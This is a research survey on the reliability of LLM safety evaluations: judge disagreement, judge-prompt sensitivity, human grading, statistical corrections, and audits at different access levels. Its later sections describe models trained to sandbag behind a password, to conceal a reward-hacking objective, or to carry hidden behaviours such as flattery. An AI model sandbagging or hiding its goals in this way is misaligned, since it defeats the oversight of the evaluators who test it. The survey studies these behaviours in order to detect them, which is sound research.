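Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired the prompts from each of five benchmarks with each benchmark's scorer, giving 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three "abliterated" models (altered to stop them refusing), and six other fine-tuned models, some specialised in finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers labelled that answer.

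The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked 97 per cent of the answers to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe. The StrongREJECT scorer marked about 45 per cent of the same answers as unsafe, HarmEval's 35 per cent, HEx-PHI's 29 per cent and JailbreakBench's 12 per cent. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of their comparison of rankings because a scorer that fails nearly every answer cannot distinguish between models.

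Which scorer was stricter also depended on the prompts. When each scorer labelled answers to its own benchmark's prompts, HarmEval gave an average unsafe score of 0.57 and StrongREJECT 0.21. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, StrongREJECT was stricter. A correction calculated on one set of prompts could therefore shift scores in the wrong direction on another.

The researchers held the prompts fixed while changing the scorer, then did the reverse. The median standard deviation of the unsafe rate was 0.155 when they swapped scorers and 0.099 when they swapped prompts. This suggests that the choice of scorer matters more, but the difference held for only 8 of the 13 models and was borderline significant (p = 0.05). The researchers call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive". They also swapped each scorer as a whole, so the experiment cannot show whether the judge model, the rubric or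 the threshold caused the variation.

The JailbreakBench scorer gave the most consistent results across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this consistency to the JailbreakBench scorer's strict requirement for specific details. Results may also vary less when a scorer marks few answers as unsafe.

Changing the combination of prompts and scorer had little effect on the rankings of the safest and least safe models. On a ranking from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest), Gemma-2 always placed between 11 and 13, and two of the abliterated models always placed between 1 and 4. The middle of the table was much less stable. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, moved across nine positions, and two other specialised models moved across six. Because the prompts changed as well as the scorer, these movements overstate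 the effect of changing the judge alone.

### The multitrait-multimethod test

Two benchmarks may both report a "privacy" score without measuring the same thing. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske introduced a test for this problem in psychology, the *multitrait-multimethod test*, which measures several traits with several methods. If the methods work, scores for the same trait should correlate across methods (the *convergent* correlation), and more strongly than scores for different traits measured by the same method (the *discriminant* correlation). If the discriminant correlation is higher, the scores depend more on the method than on the trait.

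Khan and Hadfield-Menell treated harm categories as traits and benchmarks as methods, and correlated the rankings of the 13 models.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
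| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Privacy fails the test, and fraud passes by only 0.029, a margin that means little with 13 models. The gap between 0.842 for fraud and 0.290 for privacy is more informative. Benchmarks largely agree on which models help with fraud, but a model's rank on privacy depends heavily on which benchmark the evaluator chose. The high figures in the right-hand column suggest that each benchmark mostly measures a model's general willingness to comply, whatever the category.

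Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most. In these cases, the model had explained how a harmful practice works without giving usable steps, reflected on a hypothetical harm, or refused but then discussed the topic. Some scorers also counted a user's stated bad intent, while others scored only how specific the answer was. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, partly because they matched categories by name, and two benchmarks may put different requests under "privacy". Each benchmark also has its own prompts, so the scorers are only one possible cause of the disagreement.

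In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast when they had six judges label the same answers from GPT-4o-mini. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For requests about violence, crime and similar harms, the judges' verdicts on whether an answer was safe matched 92 per cent of the time, and alpha was 0.60. For advice in regulated fields such as finance and for automated decisions about people, the verdicts matched 74 per cent of the time, but alpha was −0.04.

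Alpha can be this low despite 74 per cent agreement because most judges called nearly every answer safe. Two judges who each labelled 90 per cent of answers "safe" at random would agree 82 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement may also come from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of the advice as unsafe because a language model should not give it. If five judges labelled every answer safe and a sixth labelled every answer unsafe, pairs of judges would agree 67 per cent of the time and alpha would be negative. The low alpha may therefore reflect disagreement about what AI models should be allowed to do more than careless labelling.

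### Whether a shared judge makes tests look alike

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same logic on a much larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of ability and safety and kept the 48 with reliable rankings. For every pair, they calculated how closely the two rankings of the models agreed.

They then tested what predicted agreement between two rankings among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Whether both benchmarks used a judge or neither did was a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 0.526. Measuring the same concept had no positive effect (−0.058). When they divided the formats into multiple choice, free text with exact matching and free text with a judge, sharing a format and measuring the same concept both predicted agreement, but format had the larger coefficient (0.275 against 0.138).

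This result probably overstates the effect of judges. In this analysis, only safety benchmarks used a judge, so dividing benchmarks by whether they use one nearly divides them into tests of refusal and tests of general ability. Reasoning and comprehension tests are both in the second group, and rankings on different ability tests tend to agree anyway. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark provides clearer evidence because it grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the refusal tests that used a judge, though this is only one benchmark.

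The effect also persisted when Desai and colleagues re-scored four benchmarks with Llama-3.3-70B instead of Qwen3-30B, and the gap between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58. Their finding therefore concerns the difference between judged free text and other formats, and does not show that replacing one judge with another changes the rankings.

### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, changed only the wording of the judge's instructions, keeping the judge model and the definition of harm fixed. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the answers under 12 versions of the instructions. Each version asked it either to check each claim separately or to give an overall verdict, and either gave it the role of an expert or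 did not. Each of these four combinations had three wordings.

| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek's rate moved by 24.2 percentage points, and small changes of phrasing accounted for much of this. The rate was 20.3 per cent when the judge prompt began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and 37.5 per cent when it began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". There is no obvious reason in the wording for the second to be so much stricter.

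The effect depended on the type of request. Across the 12 wordings, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests and by no more than 5.4 points for any other category. It did not vary for harassment because the judge found no harmful answers there under any wording. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so a swing of 39.6 points there would move the overall rate by about 10 points. The change in the overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how wording affects scores for weapons or cybercrime.

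Zhang compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which counts the pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Six models form 15 pairs, so if two rankings differ on one pair, tau is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. Tau averaged 0.89 between the rankings from Zhang's different wordings, so two rankings typically differed on about one pair or none.

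GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 were the least stable pair. GLM-5 had the higher harmful rate under nine wordings and the lower rate under two, and the models tied under one. To see whether this depended on the choice of requests, Zhang drew 1,000 new samples from the original 400 requests, allowing repeats. In 83.6 per cent of the samples, at least two wordings gave different results for which model was safer. A sample counted even if the order of these two similar models differed under only one of the 12 wordings, so the figure is not the share of wordings that reversed the order. DeepSeek, by contrast, had the highest harmful rate under all 12 wordings.

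Sonnet 4.6 also judged its own answers, which could have affected its position relative to GLM-5. A small medical study suggests this risk is real. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed half of the final message from 50 health conversations and tested whether four models recognised that information was missing. The same four models then judged the saved answers. GPT-5.5 approved 86 per cent of its own answers, while Claude Opus 4.8 approved 78 per cent of them, Grok 4.3 67 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 64 per cent. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it was the only judge and third when all four judges counted.

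Part of this gap arises because GPT-5.5 was a lenient judge of every model, approving at least as large a share of each model's answers as any other judge did. After adjusting for leniency, Afrasyab estimated that GPT-5.5 gave its own answers an advantage of about 10 points, but the uncertainty range included zero. Opus 4.8 ranked first under every judge.

### Unstable scores or close pairs

These results support two readings. Safety scores may depend so heavily on the judge that they are a poor measure of the model's safety. Alternatively, judges may differ in strictness but still agree on which models are clearly safer, so that changing the judge only switches the ranks of models with close scores.

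Several studies of saved answers favour the second reading. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade answers that GPT-5.4 had scored, and the two judges agreed on 99.6 per cent of verdicts. The rank correlation between their orderings of nine models was 0.98, about what a single swap between neighbours would produce. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI that acts in physical settings, changing the judge moved none of five models' scores by more than 1.5 points. Only three models changed places, and their scores lay within 1.9 points of one another. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) re-scored 15,822 answers in Bengali and found overall attack success rates of 53.6 and 50.0 per cent under the two judges, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between their orderings of the models.

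The *EmbodiSafety* judges had reference answers and detailed criteria, which leave less room for interpretation than asking whether an explanation is harmful. Judges can also disagree more about rankings on tests of general quality. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a tau between 0.42 and 0.87 for pairs of judges on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general helpfulness. A tau of 0.42 means that two judges put 29 per cent of the ranked pairs in opposite orders. Some answers in that study were cut short, which may have affected the result.

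Changing the judge can also greatly alter the size of the differences between models, even when their order stays the same. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether models encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. Its two judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. Under one judge, the worst model scored 7.1 times as high as the best, but under the other only 2.4 times. The two judges' scores also led to different conclusions about statistical significance in 10 of 24 tests. The second judge rarely gave the lowest mark, so it gave a neutral rating to behaviour that the first judge rated as good. Gringras found a similar problem when comparing a judge with a program that detects refusals from keywords. Using the program would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

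The evidence supports the second reading only when the same judge scores every model. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe of Zhang's six models under every wording, but its lowest harmful rate was 13.3 per cent, and GLM-5, Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 each exceeded that under some other wording. A reader who took DeepSeek's score from one report and GLM-5's from another could therefore put even this clearly separated pair in the wrong order. The wording can also determine whether a model meets a fixed limit. If a regulator allowed a harmful rate of up to 20 per cent, DeepSeek would pass under three of the 12 wordings and fail under nine.

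### What disagreement leaves open

None of these comparisons shows which judge is right. Zhang had no human labels and concludes that benchmarks are under-specified, which does not mean they are inaccurate. The strictest wording may best match what the benchmark's designers meant by harm, or it may flag harmless answers. Averaging the 12 results would not show which judge is right either, because the average depends on which wordings the researcher wrote.

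Agreement between judges does not show that their verdicts are correct, since two judges can make the same mistake, and a single judge can repeat its own mistakes consistently. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on general comparisons of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for consistency when they judged the same pairs again, but both strongly favoured answers in a particular position. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. To check whether a judge's verdicts are correct, researchers need an outside standard, usually human labels.

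## Studies of human grading

Human labels suit comparisons across access levels because graders need only the text of an answer, not the model's probabilities. The same people can grade replies from open and closed models. Researchers could therefore use human grades to compare two text-based protocols on one scale, provided that the graders agree on what counts as harmful. This does not work for likelihood scoring, which produces no text to read.

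### How researchers collect the labels

A grader usually sees the original request, the model's answer and a written rubric. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety study, two people graded 185 answers without knowing which model wrote each one or the automated judges' decisions. Without this blinding, graders might be more lenient with borderline answers from a model they know has a good reputation.

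Larger projects hire graders. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 labels on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. The researchers graded 2,370 answers themselves and sent the rest to a commercial labelling service, whose workers first had to pass a ten-example quiz. When they checked 90 assignments, the researchers found 95 per cent agreement on whether answers were harmful. They counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. StrongREJECT's rubric is based on how specific and convincing an answer is, so two careful teams using these different rubrics could give the same useless recipe opposite labels.

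Human labels also contain plain mistakes. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a ranking by the research organisation FAR.AI, reviewers who had not seen the earlier verdicts relabelled 84 answers on which the judge and the first human grader had disagreed. They reversed 18 of the human labels. Because they rechecked only the disagreements, the recheck could raise the judge's measured accuracy but not lower it, and any mistake that the judge and the first grader shared stayed in the data.

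Even one person's labels vary over time. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, a grader relabelled 124 answers after an interval and gave 93 per cent of them the same label as before. This figure is a rough upper limit on how closely any judge could match that grader.

### Agreement beyond chance

Like Krippendorff's alpha, *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

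κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept the same share of harmful labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people agreed on 92.57 per cent of answers, but kappa was only 0.664. One marked 161 answers as harmful and the other 103. These figures imply a sample of about 1,050 answers, so the graders' harmful rates were 15.3 and 9.8 per cent. By chance, both would say "harmful" 1.5 per cent of the time and "harmless" 76.4 per cent, which makes 77.9 per cent in all:

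κ = (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779) ≈ 0.66

If each grader had called half of the answers harmful, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.85. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of answers as well as on the graders, so a lower kappa in one study does not by itself mean its graders were worse. On a benchmark of general preferences, Norman and colleagues found that 85 per cent raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48.

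The graders in the multilingual study had an agreement score of 0.963, disagreeing on one of 183 answers. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports 0.55 for prompts chosen because a strong safety classifier had got them wrong. People can agree almost perfectly on whether a typical answer complies with a harmful request, but much less on borderline cases.

### Expertise, culture and type of harm

Graders with professional training can still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists rated each answer on eight five-point scales, including harm, empathy and boundaries. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation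 in ratings that comes from real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor.

The lowest figure was for boundaries, or how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI model. In interviews, one psychiatrist said they gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI. Another accepted an answer that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2, so the average was a 3, which neither had given.

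The raters disagreed more about answers that might support suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.598 points) than about those on ADHD (0.461), though the gap is small on a five-point scale. The correlation also falls when the answers are similar in quality, which may partly explain the low figures. The study shows that experts can disagree consistently, but it had too few raters (three) to show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

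Agreement also varies with language and type of harm. In *BabelSafe* (2026), graders in 13 language settings matched the benchmark's labels 81.6 per cent of the time overall, but only 72.6 per cent of the time on answers written to fall near the edge of a policy. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, measured agreement between human graders and a GPT-4o judge, and found a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. Some of that variation may come from the judge.

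Part of the disagreement comes from who the graders are. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that graders' ethnicity and political affiliation affected how heavily they weighed harm to children, though the effects were small. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores on average than men did. Two laboratories that hire graders in different countries may therefore apply different standards, even if all the graders are careful.

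### Six evaluators against human labels

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated evaluators on two sets of human-labelled answers. JailbreakQR has 400 answers from four models under five attacks. Three people labelled each answer as failed, partly successful or successful, and the majority decided the label. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks and leaves out refusals, so it contains more of the ambiguous cases. Its human graders counted 73 of the answers as successful attacks.

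Five of the six evaluators need a general-purpose model as the judge. Mu gave all five the same one, a version of Qwen with its refusals removed, so that differences between their results would come from their instructions and procedures. The sixth, HarmBench's classifier, is itself a model trained to judge.

JADES did best on both sets. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions, scores how well the answer deals with each and combines the scores. It matched the human labels on 92.3 per cent of JailbreakQR and 95.2 per cent of JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second with 89.5 and 93.0 per cent, and HarmBench came third. The evaluator from JailbreakBench, which gives one overall verdict, had the lowest combined score for precision and recall on JailbreakQR. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and *recall*, another name for the true positive rate, is the share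 of harmful answers that the evaluator flags.

On JailMeter-Eva, JailbreakBench's evaluator was right 85.5 per cent of the time. An evaluator that called every attack a failure would have been right 78 per cent of the time. The published rates imply that JailbreakBench's evaluator found about 55 of the 73 successful attacks and wrongly counted about 30 failed attacks as successes. These errors partly cancel, so it would report a success rate of 26 per cent, close to the human figure of 22 per cent. On a model that gave fewer harmful answers, the false alarms would outnumber the missed successes by a wider margin.

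The comparison uses only two datasets, both in English. JADES's lead over StrongREJECT is about 11 answers on one and 7 on the other, which could be due to chance. Each dataset comes from a team that also built one of the evaluators, although JADES also did best on the other team's dataset. Mu counted partly successful attacks as successes, which puts evaluators that count only complete answers at a disadvantage. The results also combine the four models in JailbreakQR, so they don't show whether an evaluator grades all four the same way.

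*A Coin Flip for Safety* reached a much bleaker conclusion. It found that four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, performed close to chance. The difference lies largely in which answers people graded. The researchers ran attacks that could make up to 10,000 attempts per request and sent people only the answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. The human graders called 1,437 of these 6,642 answers harmful, or 22 per cent. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but it also reports that marks became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, which fits the counts.)

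Both studies can be right, because a judge's flags are less often correct when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a judge flags 90 per cent of harmful answers and 6 per cent of harmless ones. If half of all answers are harmful, 94 per cent of its flags are correct. If only one answer in 100 is harmful, as may happen when an attack makes thousands of attempts, 13 per cent are correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* is good evidence that false alarms can inflate the scores of such attacks. It is much weaker evidence of a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, and it cannot show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

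### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Evaluators who know a judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) can work back from its score to α, the true share of harmful answers. Solving the formula for the expected score, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), gives:

α = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, models A and B were equally harmful but scored 0.46 and 0.60. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to these scores, it gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50 for model A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50 for model B.

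The correction works only if the evaluator measures error rates separately for each model. Measuring them on A and applying them to B would put B at (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes comparing TPR − FPR between models as a warning sign, but cautions that equal values do not prove the rates can be shared. Here TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both models, so the check would not detect the problem.

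If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, and it flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones, a more harmful model always has a higher expected score, so the errors don't change the ranking by expected score. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) simulated random judge errors 1,000 times and found that the rankings stayed mostly stable, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. As the paper notes, the simulation does not rule out systematic bias.

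Studies that report a judge's errors separately for each tested model suggest that error rates often differ between models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, HarmBench's classifier was right on as few as 45 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58 per cent of those from Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Both figures come from answers that another judge had already flagged.

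Fiedler gives a clearer demonstration, though with exam questions instead of safety tests. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but in the scores from the judge, Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates increased the error. It put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates, the same formula gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. The interval was this wide because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the formula divided by a number close to zero.

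### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

Evaluators have to estimate the TPR and FPR from answers that people have labelled, and with few labels the estimates are rough. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

variance = [s(1 − s)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

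Here s is the judge's score on n answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers that people labelled. Collecting more automated verdicts shrinks only the first term. The final division magnifies all the errors, multiplying the variance by 2.8 for model A.

*Prediction-powered inference* starts with the judge's score on a large set of answers and adds the average difference between human and judge grades (human minus judge) on a small set graded by both. Suppose the judge flags 46 per cent of 10,000 answers. On another 100 answers chosen at random from the same model, people call 50 harmful and the judge flags 44. The judge's rate appears to be 6 points too low, so the estimate is 52 per cent.

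A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

estimate = human rate on the labelled set + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled set)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge. The best weight for model A is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 0.50 + 0.6 × (0.46 − 0.44), or 51 per cent. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so it does little harm to the estimate.

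The table shows the approximate 95 per cent margin of error, in percentage points, for each method when applied to model A, whose true rate is 50 per cent. The margins are for the case where automated verdicts are unlimited and half of the labelled answers are harmful.

| Human labels | Solving for α | Human labels alone | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±18.4 | ±13.9 | ±11.1 |
| 100 | ±13.0 | ±9.8 | ±7.8 |
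| 200 | ±9.2 | ±6.9 | ±5.5 |
| 1,000 | ±4.1 | ±3.1 | ±2.5 |

With this judge, solving for α is less precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that when half of the answers are harmful, a judge with equal false-positive and false-negative rates must be more than about 85 per cent accurate before solving for α is worthwhile. When 10 per cent are harmful, it must be about 93 per cent accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

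PPI++ gives a more precise estimate than solving for α from the same labels, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more efficient for yes-or-no verdicts. However, PPI++ requires people to grade a representative sample of answers from every model under test. Solving for α lets an evaluator reuse old labels even if the new model gives harmful answers more or less often, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Both methods need adjustment if people grade mainly the hardest answers, because the judge's errors on those are not typical.

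*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few human labels, and its software requires at least 15. With 50 labels for each of two models, PPI++ would leave a margin of error of about 16 points on the difference between their scores. That many labels is enough to expose a badly biased judge but not to separate two similar models.

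MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, published each system's overall grade in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) but withheld scores for individual types of harm. It withheld them because the judge's error rate was above target and it could not yet report margins of error that included the judge's uncertainty.

### When graders disagree about harm

All these corrections assume that each answer has one true label. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and treat human disagreement as absent or settled by a rule. If graders disagree and no rule settles it, the correction has no fixed target. In the study where one grader marked 161 answers as harmful and the other 103, the judge marked 163. The judge's overall rate was therefore almost exactly right by the first grader's labels but about 58% too high by the second's. Collecting more labels from both graders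 would not show whose labels to treat as true.

Disagreement between graders can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose 10 per cent of model A's answers give usable instructions for harm and the rest are plain refusals. Model B gives usable instructions in 5 per cent of its answers, but another 20 per cent explain in general terms how a crime works. A grader who counts only usable instructions as harmful gives A a rate of 10 per cent and B a rate of 5. A grader who also counts the explanations gives A 10 per cent and B 25. Averaging the two graders' rates gives 10 per cent for A and 15 for B, so A looks safer, but this ranking depends on the weight given to each definition.

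Jafari and colleagues found signs that agreement among psychiatrists depends on which model they are rating. The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries when rating GPT-5, with an average deviation of 0.92 points, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4. Agreement measured on one model's answers may therefore not apply to another's.

If a majority vote decides each label, the score estimates the share of answers that most members of a particular panel would call harmful, rather than the share that are harmful. These scores can reasonably be compared across models if the same panel, or one recruited in the same way, grades every model under the same rubric. Reporting each grader's totals separately would also show whether the ranking depends on which grader's standard is used.

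### People who attack models

People also take part in safety tests as attackers, trying to obtain a harmful answer. Attackers affect which answers there are to grade, while graders affect only how those answers are scored. A test can use people for either role and a program for the other. JailbreakQR, for instance, has human labels for answers to both jailbreaks that people wrote and prompts that programs generated.

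A person can read a refusal, work out what caused it and change tactics over a long conversation, while a program can easily try thousands of variations, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The MLCommons benchmark covers only single-message attacks, so its scores do not measure the risk from someone who keeps adapting. Suppose a human team succeeds on 50 of 100 requests with up to 20 messages per request, and a program succeeds on 30 with one message per request. The team may be more skilled, or the extra messages may explain the whole difference. To compare the attackers, an evaluator would have to give both the same requests, model access and number of messages, and have the same graders score the answers without knowing which attacker obtained them.

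## Experiments that give auditors different access to the same model

The most direct way to find out what access adds to an audit is to keep the model fixed and vary what auditors are allowed to see and do. Such experiments can also help show whether openness puts developers at a disadvantage, since auditors with more access may find more to criticise.

### Why a closer look can make a model seem worse

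The number of faults in an audit report depends on the auditor as well as the model:

expected findings = detection rate × real faults + false alarms

Suppose model A has 10 faults and model B has 20. A's auditor can study the weights. This auditor detects 60 per cent of the faults and raises one false alarm, and so reports seven findings. B's auditor has only a chat window, detects 25 per cent of the faults and raises no false alarms, and so reports five findings. A looks worse than B, although it has half as many faults. If both auditors had used only a chat window and had the same 25 per cent detection rate, the expected number of findings would have been 2.5 for A and 5 for B.

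The argument depends on deeper access raising the detection rate, which happens only with some tools and some models. It also depends on the score counting faults, but many safety evaluations measure ability instead, and closer inspection can raise or lower an ability score.

### Human teams looking for planted behaviour

To check whether an auditor is right, researchers need a model whose faults they already know. They train one to misbehave in a chosen way, then ask auditors who have not seen the training to find the fault. Researchers call this model a *model organism* and the exercise an *auditing game*.

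In the best-known auditing game, from 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the reward system used to train AI assistants, and then to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams auditing the model discovered the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The result fits the view that access matters, but there were only four teams, and they may have differed in skill. The fourth team's failure also does not show whether it needed the weights or the data, because it had neither.

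In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave the same auditors wider access in stages. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during a test. A red team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which performed worse unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting behaviors, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

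In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use *probes*, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 worked examples. It then classified two correctly, including the sandbagger it had missed. That is the same number it would have got right by flagging all five models, and one fewer than by calling them all honest.

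The improvement may not come entirely from the wider access, because the team had already spent 160 hours on the same models. But training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart. An evaluator who is allowed to train a model can therefore report a higher level of dangerous ability than one who can only prompt it, even when the model is not sandbagging.

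False alarms were the larger problem for the honest models. Some came from the probes, which reacted to the distracting habits, so deeper access gave the blue team additional evidence but also caused some of its errors.

### An investigator with interchangeable tools

Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most audits it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was correct. The investigator audited each combination of model and tool 16 times.

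| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

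The three best black-box tools outperformed every white-box tool. But a chat window is not enough to run every black-box tool. Text completion, for example, requires an interface that accepts raw text without the usual user and assistant markers, and many black-box evaluators lack one.

White-box tools helped most on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only mild training against confessing. On those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with a white-box tool. On models with stronger training against confessing, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

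Extra information can hurt because an investigator has limited time. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. In other cases the internal evidence was useful, but a simpler source was available. For one group of models biased against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a *sparse autoencoder* (a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts), and 15 with generated prompts for text completion. A more capable investigator might make better use of the internal evidence.

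The scoring also did not penalize wrong guesses as long as one of the ten was right. In a real audit, the other nine could appear in the report as false alarms.

### When looking inside adds information

White-box tools can appear useful only because they prompt an auditor to ask better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tried to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. They also trained a third of the models to explain the rule truthfully and a third to give a false explanation, and gave the rest no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions by a model, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted the model's decisions in new cases. The table shows how often the agent was right.

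| What the agent saw | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
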